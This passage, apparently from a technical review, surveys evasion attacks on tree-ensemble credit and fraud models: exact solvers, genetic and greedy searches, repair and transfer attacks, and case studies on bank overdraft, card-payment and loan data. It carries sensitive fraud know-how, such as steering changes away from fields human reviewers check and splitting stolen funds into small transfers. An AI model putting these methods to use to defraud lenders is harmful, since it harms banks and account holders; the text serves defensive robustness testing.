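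All these proofs depend on correct rules and costs, and rounding can cause errors. Solvers treat very small violations as zero, so a value may land on the wrong side of a threshold. Kantchelian and colleagues keep altered values 0.0001 away from thresholds. If a range of $40,000 is scaled to run from 0 to 1, that margin is $4, and the solver could miss an evasion that needs a value between two very close thresholds. A tester should run every reported evasion through the original model and check the rules again.

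A solver can sometimes prove that no evasion exists without finding the exact optimum. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a search algorithm that calculates bounds on a model's output. It chooses one leaf per tree. At each step, it calculates an upper bound on the score by adding the outputs chosen so far to the highest output still possible in each remaining tree. If the attacker needs a positive score and the upper bound is below zero, no evasion exists, even if the search stops early.

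For the loan applicant, who needs a total of zero or less, the search looks for the lowest score instead. With 5 inquiries, the lowest outputs add up to −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so an evasion might exist. If the lender offers only 36-month loans and the applicant needs at least $13,000, the instalment can't be $400 or less, so the lowest total becomes −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. This proves that no evasion exists.

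Veritas rejects a partial combination of leaves as soon as no valid record could reach them. This check is easy when the constraints are bounds on single features, but it can be hard when they relate features to each other. Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on boosted trees, with 2,160 random problems on each of four datasets and a 30-second limit per search. It found the exact answer three to five times as often as an earlier method. However, the random constraints were only bounds on single features, and none of the datasets was about fraud or credit.

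### How long solvers take

Parmentier and Vidal's mixed-integer program, OCEAN, took a few seconds per record on eight datasets, with random forests of 100 trees and a maximum depth of 5. The previous mixed-integer program needed a 0/1 variable for every leaf and every possible feature level. OCEAN needs one for each depth level in each tree, so five for a tree of depth 5, plus those for categories and other yes/no features.

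*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared OCEAN with several alternatives, including the paper's own method, CPCF. CPCF uses constraint programming, which repeatedly removes values that can't be part of any solution. For each numeric feature, it chooses an interval between thresholds instead of an exact value.

The table shows seconds per record for forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5. The 2021 times are means and the 2026 times are medians.

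| Dataset | OCEAN (2021 test) | OCEAN (2026 test) | CPCF (2026 test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 1.34 | 15.74 | 3.06 |
| German Credit | 1.16 | 13.92 | 3.36 |
| Adult (incomes) | 1.22 | 10.31 | 4.62 |
| Phishing | 0.52 | 6.84 | 2.07 |
| Spambase (emails) | 2.73 | 61.92 | 11.58 |

OCEAN's two columns aren't directly comparable because Khouna and colleagues used different computers and stricter numerical settings, and they included the time needed to build the program. Without that time, OCEAN and CPCF were about equally fast. A tester who can build the program once and reuse it for thousands of records may therefore gain little from switching to CPCF.

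Solver speed also depends on the type of ensemble. MaxSAT was the fastest method in most of the tests on random forests where each tree casts one vote for a class. It works with true/false statements and minimises the total weight of those it breaks. Khouna and colleagues took it from 2025 work by Alesya Raevskaya and Tuomo Lehtonen. MaxSAT was slow when trees output probabilities or scores, because it has to express sums of decimals in true/false logic, so it is a poor choice for boosted trees.

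These timings are weak evidence about constrained attacks. Parmentier and Vidal only fixed each person's sex and stopped age from falling, while Khouna and colleagues left out even those rules. Neither study timed a solver on a relation like the instalment formula. CPCF would also need extra variables for that formula, because an interval doesn't determine the exact instalment.

Both groups tested a plausibility rule based on an isolation forest, a set of random trees that gives unusual records a high outlier score. The rule roughly doubled OCEAN's time in the 2021 test. In the 2026 test, it raised CPCF's median time on the credit-card data from 3.06 to 12.85 seconds. The rule isn't a domain constraint, because the researchers set its limit so that about 10% of the training records count as outliers. An attacker could submit a record as unusual as those, so a test that enforces the rule may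 overstate the cost of evasion. In the 2021 test, the rule raised the average cost on the credit-card data from 0.03 to 0.56.

### When the search doesn't finish

No known method solves every case of this problem quickly. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any input with the desired decision is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve many other hard problems quickly. They start from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each of the n clauses becomes a tree that outputs +1 if the clause holds and −n if it doesn't. The total is positive only if every clause holds, so finding an input with a positive total solves 3-SAT.

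Models trained to resist evasion can be especially slow to check. Kantchelian and colleagues trained 1,000 boosted trees of depth 6 on images of digits, adding altered images during training. Their solver was still searching for an optimal evasion after a day on a six-core processor. They then limited each search to an hour and reported the best evasion found, which gives only an upper bound on the minimum.

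In the best-known failure on credit data, Ghamizi and colleagues ran the Kantchelian attack on HELOC, a public dataset about home-equity credit lines, with simple rules that each involved at most two features. After 20 hours, it had produced no valid evasion. They blame the limits of SAT solvers, which look for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. But the original attack uses a mixed-integer program and Gurobi, so either their description is wrong or they tested a different version.

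The paper describes the run as exploratory and doesn't report the size of the forest or the solver's settings. The run ended without a proof, so it doesn't show that the model was safe. It also doesn't show that exact methods fail on credit data in general. In the 2026 comparison, OCEAN and CPCF each found the cheapest change and proved that it was the cheapest for more than 99% of records, within 15 minutes per record, but without domain rules like those in the HELOC test.

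Production models may still be too large for exact solvers. The BGL BNP Paribas overdraft forest has 500 trees with up to eight levels. Khouna and colleagues tested 500 trees at depth 5 and 100 trees at depth 8, but not 500 trees at depth 8.

A tester can set a time limit for each record and report the unfinished searches separately, so that even a partly finished run gives bounds on the success rate. If the solver finds valid evasions for 400 of 1,000 starting records, proves that 500 have none and runs out of time on the other 100, the constrained success rate of a perfect attack is between 40% and 50%.

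## How do search attacks find valid evasions?

If an ensemble is too large for an exact solver, or its rules are hard to write as linear conditions, a tester can use a search attack instead. A search attack proposes altered records, checks how the model scores them and uses the scores to decide what to try next.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Rules it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | a score for every record it tries | any rule with a penalty function |
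| Greedy graph search | a score for every record it tries | any rule a program can check, if single steps lead from one valid record to another |
| Repair | nothing | bounds, allowed values, one-hot blocks and formulas that compute one field from others |
| Transfer | nothing until the attacker submits the record | the same rules as the attack that produced the record |

None of these methods needs the tree model's gradient. Repair isn't a complete attack, but other attacks can include it as a step.

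### Genetic search with weights

A genetic algorithm keeps a group of candidate records, called a population. In each round, or generation, it mixes pairs of candidates, changes the results at random and keeps the better ones. Ghamizi and colleagues used this idea in CoEvA2, their attack on the bank's overdraft forest. CoEvA2 tries to minimise a single number for each candidate:

fitness = 2 × model score + 1 × distance + 100 × (1 / overdraft amount) + 1,000 × average penalty

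The model score is the forest's probability for "reject", and the distance is the L2 distance from the original request. The third term favours large overdrafts, because the attacker wants money. The last term averages the penalties for broken rules. The researchers set the weights to match the bank's priorities, with validity first and the overdraft amount second. For each starting request, CoEvA2 works like this:

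1. It creates 40 candidates by giving the 16 mutable features random values. Each value respects its own feature's bounds and allowed values, but the candidates may break relational constraints.
2. It compares candidates two at a time and keeps the one with the lower fitness, which leaves 20.
3. It mixes pairs of survivors to produce 20 children.
4. It changes each mutable feature of each child with a probability of 1 in 16, so a child gets one random change on average.
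5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 10,000 generations, then returns the valid records in the final population.

Keeping invalid candidates lets the search pass through them to reach a valid record. The distance term keeps candidates near the original record, which is valid. When Ghamizi and colleagues removed this term, the search found no valid records.

Even with a penalty weight of 1,000, a valid candidate can rank below an invalid one. Suppose a candidate breaks one of ten rules by 0.1% of that rule's scale. The average penalty is 0.0001, which adds 0.1 to the fitness. If breaking the rule lowers the model score from 0.6 to 0.5, the fitness falls by 0.2, so the invalid candidate ranks higher. CoEvA2 can therefore find a valid evasion and lose it before the final generation. A tester can avoid this by saving every valid evasion as it appears.

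The attack creates about 20 new candidates in each of 10,000 generations, so it queries the model roughly 200,000 times per starting request. Attacking 4,000 requests took about 24 days on six processor cores. A bank can run this attack on its own model, but an outsider could hardly submit that many overdraft requests.

### Genetic search without weights

The later attack by Simonetto and colleagues, MoEvA2, drops the overdraft term, which only makes sense for one bank's problem. It also treats the model score, the distance and the total penalty as three separate objectives. It keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one.

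The search starts from copies of the original record, which worked better than random records in the researchers' early tests. The original already satisfies every rule, while a loan with a random amount, term and instalment would almost never fit the instalment formula.

As an example of one generation, we can use the three-tree lender from earlier, which rejects the applicant if the total is above zero. The applicant starts with a $15,000 loan over 36 months and 5 credit inquiries. The population holds four records, shown in the first four rows of the table, and the search adds two children, shown in the last two. Distance is measured in scaled L2, and the formula error is the gap between the recorded instalment and the correct one.

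| Amount | Months | Instalment | Total | Distance | Formula error | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 36 | $498 | +3 | 0 | $0 | yes |
| $14,000 | 36 | $498 | +1 | 0.025 | $33 | yes |
| $15,000 | 36 | $400 | +1 | 0.076 | $98 | no |
| $15,000 | 60 | $498 | +3 | 1.000 | $165 | no |
| $14,000 | 36 | $400 | −1 | 0.080 | $65 | yes |
| $13,000 | 36 | $400 | −1 | 0.091 | $32 | yes |

- **Crossover:** The search swaps a stretch of neighbouring columns between two parents. The $14,000 child takes its amount from one parent and its $400 instalment from another.
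- **Mutation:** The search changes some mutable features at random, within their bounds. The $13,000 child inherits an amount of $15,000, and a random change cuts it by $2,000.
- **Selection:** The search drops the record with $15,000 and a $400 instalment, because the record with $14,000 and a $498 instalment has the same total, a shorter distance and a smaller error. It drops the 60-month record because the original has the same total and is better on the other two objectives. Nothing dominates the remaining four, so they form the next generation.

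If too many candidates remain, MoEvA2 keeps a set that covers different trade-offs between the objectives. Simonetto and colleagues describe the choice of parents as pairwise contests in their main text but as random in their appendix, so anyone reproducing the attack should check the code.

Both children evade the model, but neither is a valid loan. Later generations can reduce the error by cutting the loan amount further, and the record becomes valid at about $12,043. Random changes will almost never satisfy an equation exactly, so the search needs either a tolerance or a step that recomputes the instalment.

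The search is less likely to find the other evasion, $14,000 over 60 months, because it has already dropped its only 60-month record. Even if it found that loan later, the $12,043 loan would dominate it, since both are valid and have a total of −1, but the $12,043 loan has a distance of 0.11 rather than 1.01. A tester concerned about applicants who won't repay would prefer the 60-month loan, and so should replace the distance with a cost function. The algorithm allows this because it only needs each objective's value, not its slope.

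A tree model's score changes in steps, which also makes the search harder. With three trees, cutting the request from $15,000 to $14,001 leaves the total at +3 and only worsens the distance and the formula error. A 500-tree model usually has many more thresholds, so small changes are more likely to affect its score.

Simonetto and colleagues argue that MoEvA2, unlike CoEvA2, needs no parameter tuning or expert knowledge. This is only partly true, because they still had to choose a perturbation budget and the number of generations. Ghamizi and colleagues also tried a version of their attack without weights and report little improvement over the version with weights chosen for the bank. The main advantage may be that nobody has to decide how to weigh a broken rule against a larger overdraft.

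### Greedy search over priced changes

Kireev and colleagues treat the possible records as nodes in a graph. An edge connects two records if they differ in exactly one feature, and its weight is the cost of making that change.

The search starts at the original record and looks at every single change that stays within the budget. It chooses the one with the highest value of

(f(t) − f(v)) / cost(v, t)

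Here v is the current record, t is the record after the change, and f is the model's score for the decision the attacker wants. The formula gives the improvement in score per dollar. The search moves to the chosen record, discards the alternatives and repeats.

Kireev and colleagues give two stopping rules. Their pseudocode stops at the first record that crosses the decision threshold, but their text describes a search that continues until no candidates remain and then returns the one with the best score. Stopping early should usually give a cheaper evasion, while continuing can give a larger margin past the threshold, which helps the attacker if the company reviews borderline cases by hand.

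The two-tree lender from the start shows what a greedy search can lose. The applicant wants $12,000 and uses 60% of her card limits. Her total is +3.5, and she needs zero or less. We assume that paying down her cards costs her $100 in fees and that each dollar she cuts from the request costs her a dollar.

| Step | Possible change | New total | Cost | Improvement per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
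| 1 | pay down the cards | +1 | $100 | 25.00 |
| 1 | ask for $9,999 | +0.5 | $2,001 | 1.50 |
| 1 | ask for $7,999 | −2 | $4,001 | 1.37 |
| 2 | ask for $9,999 | +0.5 | $2,001 | 0.25 |
| 2 | ask for $7,999 | −2 | $4,001 | 0.75 |

The search first has the applicant pay down her cards and then ask for $7,999, for a total cost of $4,101. Asking for $7,999 would have been enough, so the $100 she put toward the cards was wasted. A tester can remove unnecessary changes like this by undoing each change in turn and checking whether the decision stays the same.

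Kireev and colleagues compared the greedy search with one that explores records in order of cost, so the first evasion it finds is the lowest-cost one. On the IEEE-CIS payment data, the greedy search's median cost was the same as the minimum. Its average was 1.80 times the minimum, and a few evasions cost more than 100 times the minimum. These figures combine logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network. The average for TabNet alone was 1.03, so the combined average for the other two must have been above 1.80.

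This was also an easy test, because the attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device. With more features to change, a greedy search has more chances to make a bad choice.

Keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one changed the success rate by less than a percentage point. But another result from the same tests suggests that searches with one candidate miss evasions. Kireev and colleagues also tried a scoring rule based on A*, a standard search algorithm. The rule adds the cost of a change to an estimate of how far the attacker still has to go. Averaged over the three models, the search using this rule succeeded for 55.62% of records with a $30 budget but only 53.47% with no budget limit. Removing the limit can't remove any evasions, so the search without a limit must have missed some that it found with the $30 budget.

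For numerical features, the search tries only values on a grid. A coarse grid is faster to search but can miss an evasion. A defender who knows the trees' thresholds can place a grid value in each interval between them, so that the grid covers every score the model can give. An outsider who doesn't know the thresholds has to guess where to place the values.

Relational constraints cause a more basic problem. A loan's instalment depends on its amount, so changing either one alone produces an invalid record. The original loan then has no valid neighbours along these features, and the search can't move. Kireev and colleagues avoided this by using features that don't depend on each other. A tester could instead connect records by actions that change related features together, such as "cut the amount and recompute the instalment".

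### Projection and repair

Projection moves an altered record to the nearest allowed one, for example by lowering an oversized value to its maximum or shrinking the whole change to fit the budget. Repair recomputes the fields that depend on others, or restores a one-hot block to a single category. Both can run after every step of an attack.

Suppose an attack on the three-tree lender changes only the amount of the 36-month loan and then recomputes the instalment.

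| Amount tried | Recomputed instalment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | $465 | +1 |
| $13,000 | $432 | +1 |
| $12,000 | $399 | −1 |

The model always scores a possible loan, so the attack continues until it finds one that the lender accepts. Repairing the loan only at the end can undo the evasion, as with the impossible $14,000 loan with a $400 instalment described earlier.

The outcome also depends on which field the repair recomputes. A tester could repair the same impossible loan by keeping the $400 instalment and cutting the amount to $12,043, which preserves the evasion. When a paper reports that repair undid an attack, the choice of repair may be the cause rather than the strength of the model.

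One-hot repair can undo an attack too. Suppose an attack on a Visa payment changes the Visa column to 0.45 and the Mastercard column to 0.30, and the trees split both columns at 0.5. The model then treats the card as neither type, a combination it never saw in training. Repair sets the larger value to 1 and the other to 0, which makes the card a Visa again and removes the evasion. If Mastercard had the larger value, repair would change the card to a Mastercard, and the evasion might survive.

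The order of projection and repair also matters. C-PGD, a gradient attack on neural networks by Simonetto and colleagues, repairs the record first and then shrinks the change to fit the budget. Shrinking can break a non-linear rule again. For example, halfway between a loan of $15,000 over 36 months and one of $14,000 over 60 months is a loan of $14,500 over 48 months, with an instalment of $405. The lender offers no 48-month loans, and the correct instalment for one would be $382. A tester should therefore check all the rules after the last step.

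Ghamizi and colleagues tested repair on a tree model. They took an existing attack that goes through a forest's trees one by one, changing features to alter the results of each tree's tests until the forest's decision changes. They modified it to skip immutable features, check bounds after each change and update the dependent fields. Of 4,000 starting requests, 25.85% led to a changed decision, 0.20% (eight requests) led to a valid record, and none led to both.

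The researchers conclude that simple extensions of attacks that ignore constraints don't work. But the repaired records were almost never valid, so the test mainly shows that this repair method failed, and it provides little evidence about how often a working repair would undo an evasion. The method may have failed because updating one field can break a rule about another. Updating raw fields first, then totals and then ratios avoids some of these conflicts. Melo and colleagues used a similar order for payment profiles.

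### Attacks built on another model

Outsiders who can't make thousands of queries can train a neural network on similar data, attack it using gradients and submit the results to the tree model. This transfer attack works if the two models make similar mistakes. Whether a record is valid doesn't depend on the model, so the attacker can enforce the domain constraints while attacking the network.

Ghamizi and colleagues trained a network to imitate the bank's forest, but their gradient attacks on that network ignored the rules and produced no valid requests. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran transfer attacks that take the constraints into account. They used five ordinary neural networks and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The foundation models are large neural networks that other researchers trained in advance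 on artificial tables. They classify new rows using labelled examples supplied with those rows, so an attacker who uses one doesn't need to train anything.

The attack on each of these networks starts with a gradient method and then uses MoEvA2, while a direct attack on a tree model can use only MoEvA2. The table shows the percentage of records in the class of interest, such as unpaid loans, that the tree model still classifies correctly, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

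| Data | Tree model | No attack | Direct attack | Best ordinary network | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 (VIME) | 30.8 | 34.8 |
| LCLD (loans) | boosted trees | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 (VIME) | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| Phishing addresses | random forest | 95.9 | 48.3 | 76.3 (RLN) | 82.2 | 86.5 |
| Phishing addresses | boosted trees | 97.4 | 16.3 | 46.6 (TabTransformer) | 53.1 | 61.3 |
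| Intensive-care patients | random forest | 49.3 | 11.0 | 11.9 (TabNet) | 29.0 | 27.7 |
| Intensive-care patients | boosted trees | 80.4 | 35.7 | 60.8 (TabTransformer) | 57.3 | 56.7 |

Attacks built on foundation models work against trees, but they beat attacks built on the best ordinary network only against boosted trees on the intensive-care data. On the intensive-care forest, TabNet's attack was far more damaging than TabICL's, although Djilani and colleagues present TabICL as one of the best sources for attacking that forest. Foundation models probably appeal to attackers mainly because they are easy to set up.

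The "best ordinary network" column overstates an attacker's likely success, because the attacker wouldn't know in advance which network to choose. On the loan forest, the results ranged from 6.5% with VIME to 55.4% with STG. The networks also learned from the same datasets as the tree models, so an attacker with different data would probably do worse.

In the first row, the attack built on VIME unexpectedly beat the direct attack on the forest, leaving 6.5% of unpaid loans correctly classified rather than 27.5%. If all the transferred records obey the rules and the budget, at least 21% of these loans had a valid evasion that the direct attack missed. The gradient attack may have pushed records well past VIME's threshold, which would help them fool other models, while the direct attack had to rely on a score that changes only in steps.

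### When a search finds nothing

A failed search doesn't prove that a record has no valid evasion, because the search may just have needed more time. When Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 against a neural network on the CTU-13 botnet data, it succeeded for 12.92% of records after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. A tester who stopped after 100 generations would have thought the network resisted most attacks.

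Simonetto and colleagues ran their search on random forests for the same numbers of generations that they had chosen on neural networks. A forest's score changes in steps, so it may take longer to search, and some of the difference between the two model types could come from stopping the search on forests too early.

The results of a genetic search also depend on luck, because the search makes random changes. Ghamizi and colleagues ran CoEvA2 once per starting request and acknowledge that repeated runs might do better. Even if the success rate barely changes between runs, the search may fail on different records each time, so it is better to count a record as evaded if any run finds a valid evasion.

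A tester can also combine the results of genetic search, greedy search and transfer, then run an exact solver on the records for which none of them found an evasion.

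## How have credit and fraud models fared under realistic attacks?

Researchers rarely get to attack a model that a bank uses for real decisions, but in 2020 Ghamizi and colleagues attacked the random forest that BGL BNP Paribas used for overdraft decisions. Most other groups trained their own models on credit or payment data and attacked those. Much of this work dates from 2018 to 2023, so its success rates apply to the models and attacks of those years.

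### A bank's overdraft forest

When a payment would take a customer's account below zero, the bank uses a random forest to decide whether to approve the overdraft. The bank later checks whether the customer repaid on time. If it rejected the request, it uses the customer's later transactions to judge whether they would have repaid. The system handled more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. The bank trained the forest on 275,000 of them and tested it on the other 125,000. The forest classified 99% of the training requests correctly, but only 80% of the test requests.

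The forest has 500 trees and uses 46 features, 16 of which the attacker can change. Ghamizi and colleagues began with three existing attacks that ignore the domain constraints. One, the tree-path attack, is the tree-by-tree attack described earlier without the added repair steps. The other two, PGD and CW2, are gradient attacks on a network that imitates the forest. The attacks started from all the test requests that the forest had classified correctly.

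| Attack | Decision changed | Valid record that changed the decision | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-path | 74.86% | 0% | 10.64 |
| PGD | 17.30% | 0% | 0.10 |
| CW2 | 80.00% | 0% | 0.37 |

The tree-path attack may have failed partly because it often pushed values outside their allowed ranges. The paper defines features on a scale from 0 to 1, so two records with 46 features can be at most √46, or about 6.8, apart. The attack's average distance was 10.64, which exceeds that limit if the reported distances use the same scale. But CW2 also produced no valid record, even though its changes were small.

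The starting records also included good requests, so some of the changed decisions went from approval to rejection. For the constrained tests, the researchers drew 4,000 requests at random from the 19,274 test requests that the forest had correctly rejected. They attacked these with CoEvA2, their genetic search, which weighs four aims: a low model score, a short distance from the original request, few broken rules and a large overdraft. They also removed some of these aims to see which mattered.

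| Version of the search | Valid record | Decision changed | Both | Both, with an overdraft above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four aims | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Without the distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the overdraft amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Only the broken rules | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers' headline success rate of 8.45% counts only overdrafts above 1,000 currency units. At that rate, an attacker would need about 12 rejected requests to find one that works. Without the minimum, the full search has a constrained success rate of 17.2%. The version of the search without the overdraft amount found valid evasions for 18.79% of requests, so at least that share had one.

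The search needs the distance term to find valid records, even when its only objective is to satisfy the domain constraints. A real attacker has no reason to keep the distance small, so the term's only purpose here is to help the search.

The researchers also report more than 13,000 valid evasions, but these come from only about 340 requests. Each run of the search ends with a population of 40 records, so 340 runs would produce about 13,600. Many of the evasions are likely to be near-copies of each other.

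In the successful runs, the records obeyed all the rules after about 100 generations. Within 200 generations, the overdraft reached the system's maximum and stayed there. If nothing else changes, a forest gives the same output for all amounts above its highest amount threshold. This may be why the search could raise the overdraft so far without losing the approval. The bank could limit the damage by sending large overdrafts to an employee, whatever the forest decides.

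The forest's average score for these records settled around 0.35, just below its cut-off for rejection. A small change to the model could therefore undo many of the evasions.

### After retraining

Ghamizi and colleagues then generated 4,000 valid evasions, labelled them as requests to reject and retrained the forest with them. When they ran CoEvA2 again from 4,000 rejected requests they had not used before, it found no valid evasions. Its true success rate on similar requests is therefore very likely below 0.1%.

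But the researchers tested the retrained forest only against the attack that had produced its retraining examples. That attack favours the largest possible overdraft, so most of the 4,000 examples probably had amounts close to the maximum. The forest may have learned little more than to reject such requests. An attacker who asked for 2,000 might still succeed, and so might one using a different search method. Running the version without the overdraft amount would have been an easy check.

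The researchers also don't report the retrained forest's accuracy, so we can't tell whether it rejects more good customers than the original. They suggest running both forests and treating a request as a likely attack if the original approves it and the retrained one rejects it. Whether that is practical depends on how often the two forests disagree about genuine requests.

### What an evasion costs and earns

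For card payments and home loans, Kireev and colleagues measured in dollars whether an attack is worth its cost, which an approval rate doesn't show.

| | Card payments (IEEE-CIS) | Home loans (HomeCredit) |
|---|---|---|
| Records | about 600,000 | about 300,000 |
| What the attacker can change | card type, email domain and device | 28 of 33 features |
| Counted as the gain | payment amount | credit amount |
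| Accuracy of logistic regression | 62% | no better than guessing |
| Accuracy of XGBoost | 83% | 65% |
| Accuracy of TabNet | 77% | 68% |

XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, is the only tree model of the three. Random guessing would be right about half the time on both datasets, so the home-loan models are weak even before an attack. The attacker sees the model's scores. The researchers left out linked features, so these tests don't cover relational constraints.

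At the prices given earlier, changing the device and email domain costs $0.30 in total, and changing the card type costs $20. The table shows the greedy search's success rate, averaged over the three models.

| Budget per payment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| $10 | 45.32% |
| $30 | 56.57% |
| The payment amount | 56.22% |
| No limit | 68.20% |

A $10 budget covers only the device and email changes, which together cost 30 cents, while a $30 budget covers all three changes. With just the device and email changes, the attacker therefore achieved about four-fifths of the success seen at $30.

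The 68.20% success rate in the last row may be an error. All three changes together cost $20.30, so an attacker with unlimited money has no more options than one with $30. With no spending limit, searches that kept 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one succeeded 56.01% and 56.53% of the time, respectively, so 57% is a safer estimate.

The result for XGBoost is harder to determine because the paper gives the averages as numbers but shows the separate models only in charts. According to the text, the attack succeeded on close to 100% of payments against TabNet, and its success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower. If both statements hold at the $30 budget, the average implies a success rate of roughly 20% to 70% against XGBoost.

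The average profit from a successful card evasion ranged from about $10 to $125 across models and was highest against TabNet. When the attacker went ahead only if the profit reached a set minimum, the average rose to as much as $200 against TabNet and XGBoost. A higher minimum excludes small payments, which raises the average even if the attacker earns less in total.

These profits leave out failed attempts and count the whole payment as income. If a fraudster buys a $200 phone and resells it for $120, the sale is still counted as income of $200. In another test, the attacker could also raise the payment amount, at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added. The results barely changed, which is unsurprising because this attacker gains nothing from the larger payment itself.

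For home loans, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. This mainly reflects the size of the loans in the data, because the attacker never repays the loan and could spend at most $10,000 on the evasion.

The home-loan attacker could even change scores from outside credit agencies, which many other studies treat as immutable. Kireev and colleagues based this on "piggybacking", where someone with a good credit history shares an account with the applicant for a fee. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and moves the applicant's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

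10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

An applicant can raise a score from 0.5 to 0.75 for $10,000, or to 0.875 for $20,000. The largest budget in the tests is therefore enough for one of these increases. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't fully realistic, because they don't know how the agencies calculate the scores.

They also tested a detector of automated Twitter accounts, counting each follower as $1 of gain for the attacker. With a budget of $1,000 per account, the attack succeeded for 80.24% of accounts. When the attacker could spend no more on each account than it was worth, the rate fell to 21.63%, because many of the evasions possible under the fixed budget would have lost the attacker money.

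### A cut-off far below 0.5

Fraud and default are rare, so a model may give even a suspicious record a low probability of either. Companies therefore often set the cut-off well below 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) found that a low cut-off can make a standard attack tool appear to fail.

The Sony researchers trained XGBoost on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications, 300 of them rejected. They treated the rejected applications as fraud. On a validation set, a cut-off of 0.5 caught only 38.1% of the bad applications, while a cut-off of 0.192 caught 95.2%. The lower cut-off also rejected many good applicants. On the 300 test applications, the model rejected 82 bad ones, but only 42.5% of its rejections were correct, which implies about 193 rejections in total.

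Cartella and colleagues attacked those 82 applications with three methods from a public software library:

- **Boundary** starts from a record that the model accepts and moves it towards the original while keeping the decision. It needs only decisions.
- **HopSkipJump** works similarly but uses batches of decisions to estimate which way to move.
- **ZOO** estimates slopes by comparing the model's scores at nearby values. On a tree model, it learns something only if a threshold lies between those values.

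All three attacks had a success rate of 0% with the library's default settings, which assume a cut-off of 0.5. One rejected application had a score of 0.275, so the software would treat it as already accepted and leave it unchanged. A tester who relied on these settings would have reported that the model was very robust. With the real cut-off, all three attacks succeeded on all 82 applications.

ZOO needed another correction. Its usual formula rewards a record until the probability of fraud falls below the probability of no fraud, which again happens at 0.5. The researchers replaced it with

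loss = max(p − τ, 0)

where p is the predicted probability of fraud and τ is the cut-off. The loss reaches zero only when the model accepts the record.

The attacks also produced impossible values, such as a yes/no field that was neither 0 nor 1. The researchers corrected data types, negative numbers and one-hot blocks during the search. They then froze four of the 20 original features (age, credit history, other debtors, and personal status and sex), and the attacks' success rate stayed at 100%.

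Fraud systems often include a human check, so Cartella and colleagues also tried to avoid the fields that a reviewer would look at. They assumed that reviewers check 10 of the 20 features, including the loan's purpose and amount, and multiplied each change by this weight before measuring the distance:

weight = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

Here h is 1 if reviewers check the field and 0 otherwise, v is the field's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. If α, β and v are all 1, changing a checked field has a weight of 2, while changing an unchecked one has a weight of 0. The attack therefore tends to change fields that affect the model's decision but that reviewers don't check.

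| Attack | Impossible values before correction | Checked fields changed, ordinary distance | Checked fields changed, weighted distance | Checked fields changed, weighted distance and four frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 47.6% | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 87.0% | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 1.6% | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The counts are totals for all 82 applications. The Boundary attack went from changing about seven checked fields per application to changing fewer than three. ZOO changed about two under every setting, so the choice of attack mattered more than the weights.

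The 100% rate is a constrained success rate, but the constraints were loose. The one-hot rule was the only relation between features they enforced, and the attacker could change 16 of the 20 features. In one example, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the cut-off. A lender that checks bank records would notice a false account status.

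Cartella and colleagues report similar results on IEEE-CIS and a private dataset but give no details. They also built their own model from training data, attacked it, and submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a fraud system in real use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction and accepted six (13.6%) without human review.

This is rare evidence from a live system, but the sample is small. Six successes out of 44 are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 27%. The company kept the use case and the model secret, so the result isn't evidence about tree ensembles in particular. A more careful attacker might also succeed more often. The researchers suggest aiming for a lower score on their own model, which would leave more room for differences between it and the live system.

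### Attackers who know the victim's payment history

Fraud detectors compare a payment with the customer's earlier ones, so an attacker who can see the earlier payments has an advantage. Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool that hides fraud by imitating the customer's normal behaviour (*Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, 2018). They used data from a large Italian bank to show that such attacks are feasible.

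Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, extended the idea to several kinds of detector. They used about a million genuine online transfers from 2012 to 2015. The data contained no fraud, so they worked with bank experts to add artificial fraud, about 1% of the transfers. In some cases the fraudster logs in from another device with stolen details, and in others malware alters transfers on the victim's own device, so the IP address looks normal.

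The attacker can submit only raw transfers, from which the bank calculates the customer's profiles. The attack follows the same order:

1. The attacker trains a model of their own to detect fraud, which the paper calls an oracle.
2. They collect the victim's recent transfers, for example through malware on the victim's phone.
3. They propose a new transfer and calculate its features from that history.
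4. If the oracle labels the transfer as fraud, they discard it. Otherwise, they submit it to the bank.

Because the bank's features always come from real transfers, the attack can't produce contradictory totals and averages. The fraudster can also split a theft into several transfers, which Melo and colleagues' method didn't allow. For example, the fraudster could steal €10,000 in 24 hourly transfers of about €417 each.

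The researchers compared four levels of knowledge.

| Attacker | Bank's training data | How the bank calculates features | Bank's model | Victim's past transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | all |
| Grey-box | no | yes | no | one month |
| Black-box with data | yes | no | no | all |
| Black-box | no | no | no | one month |

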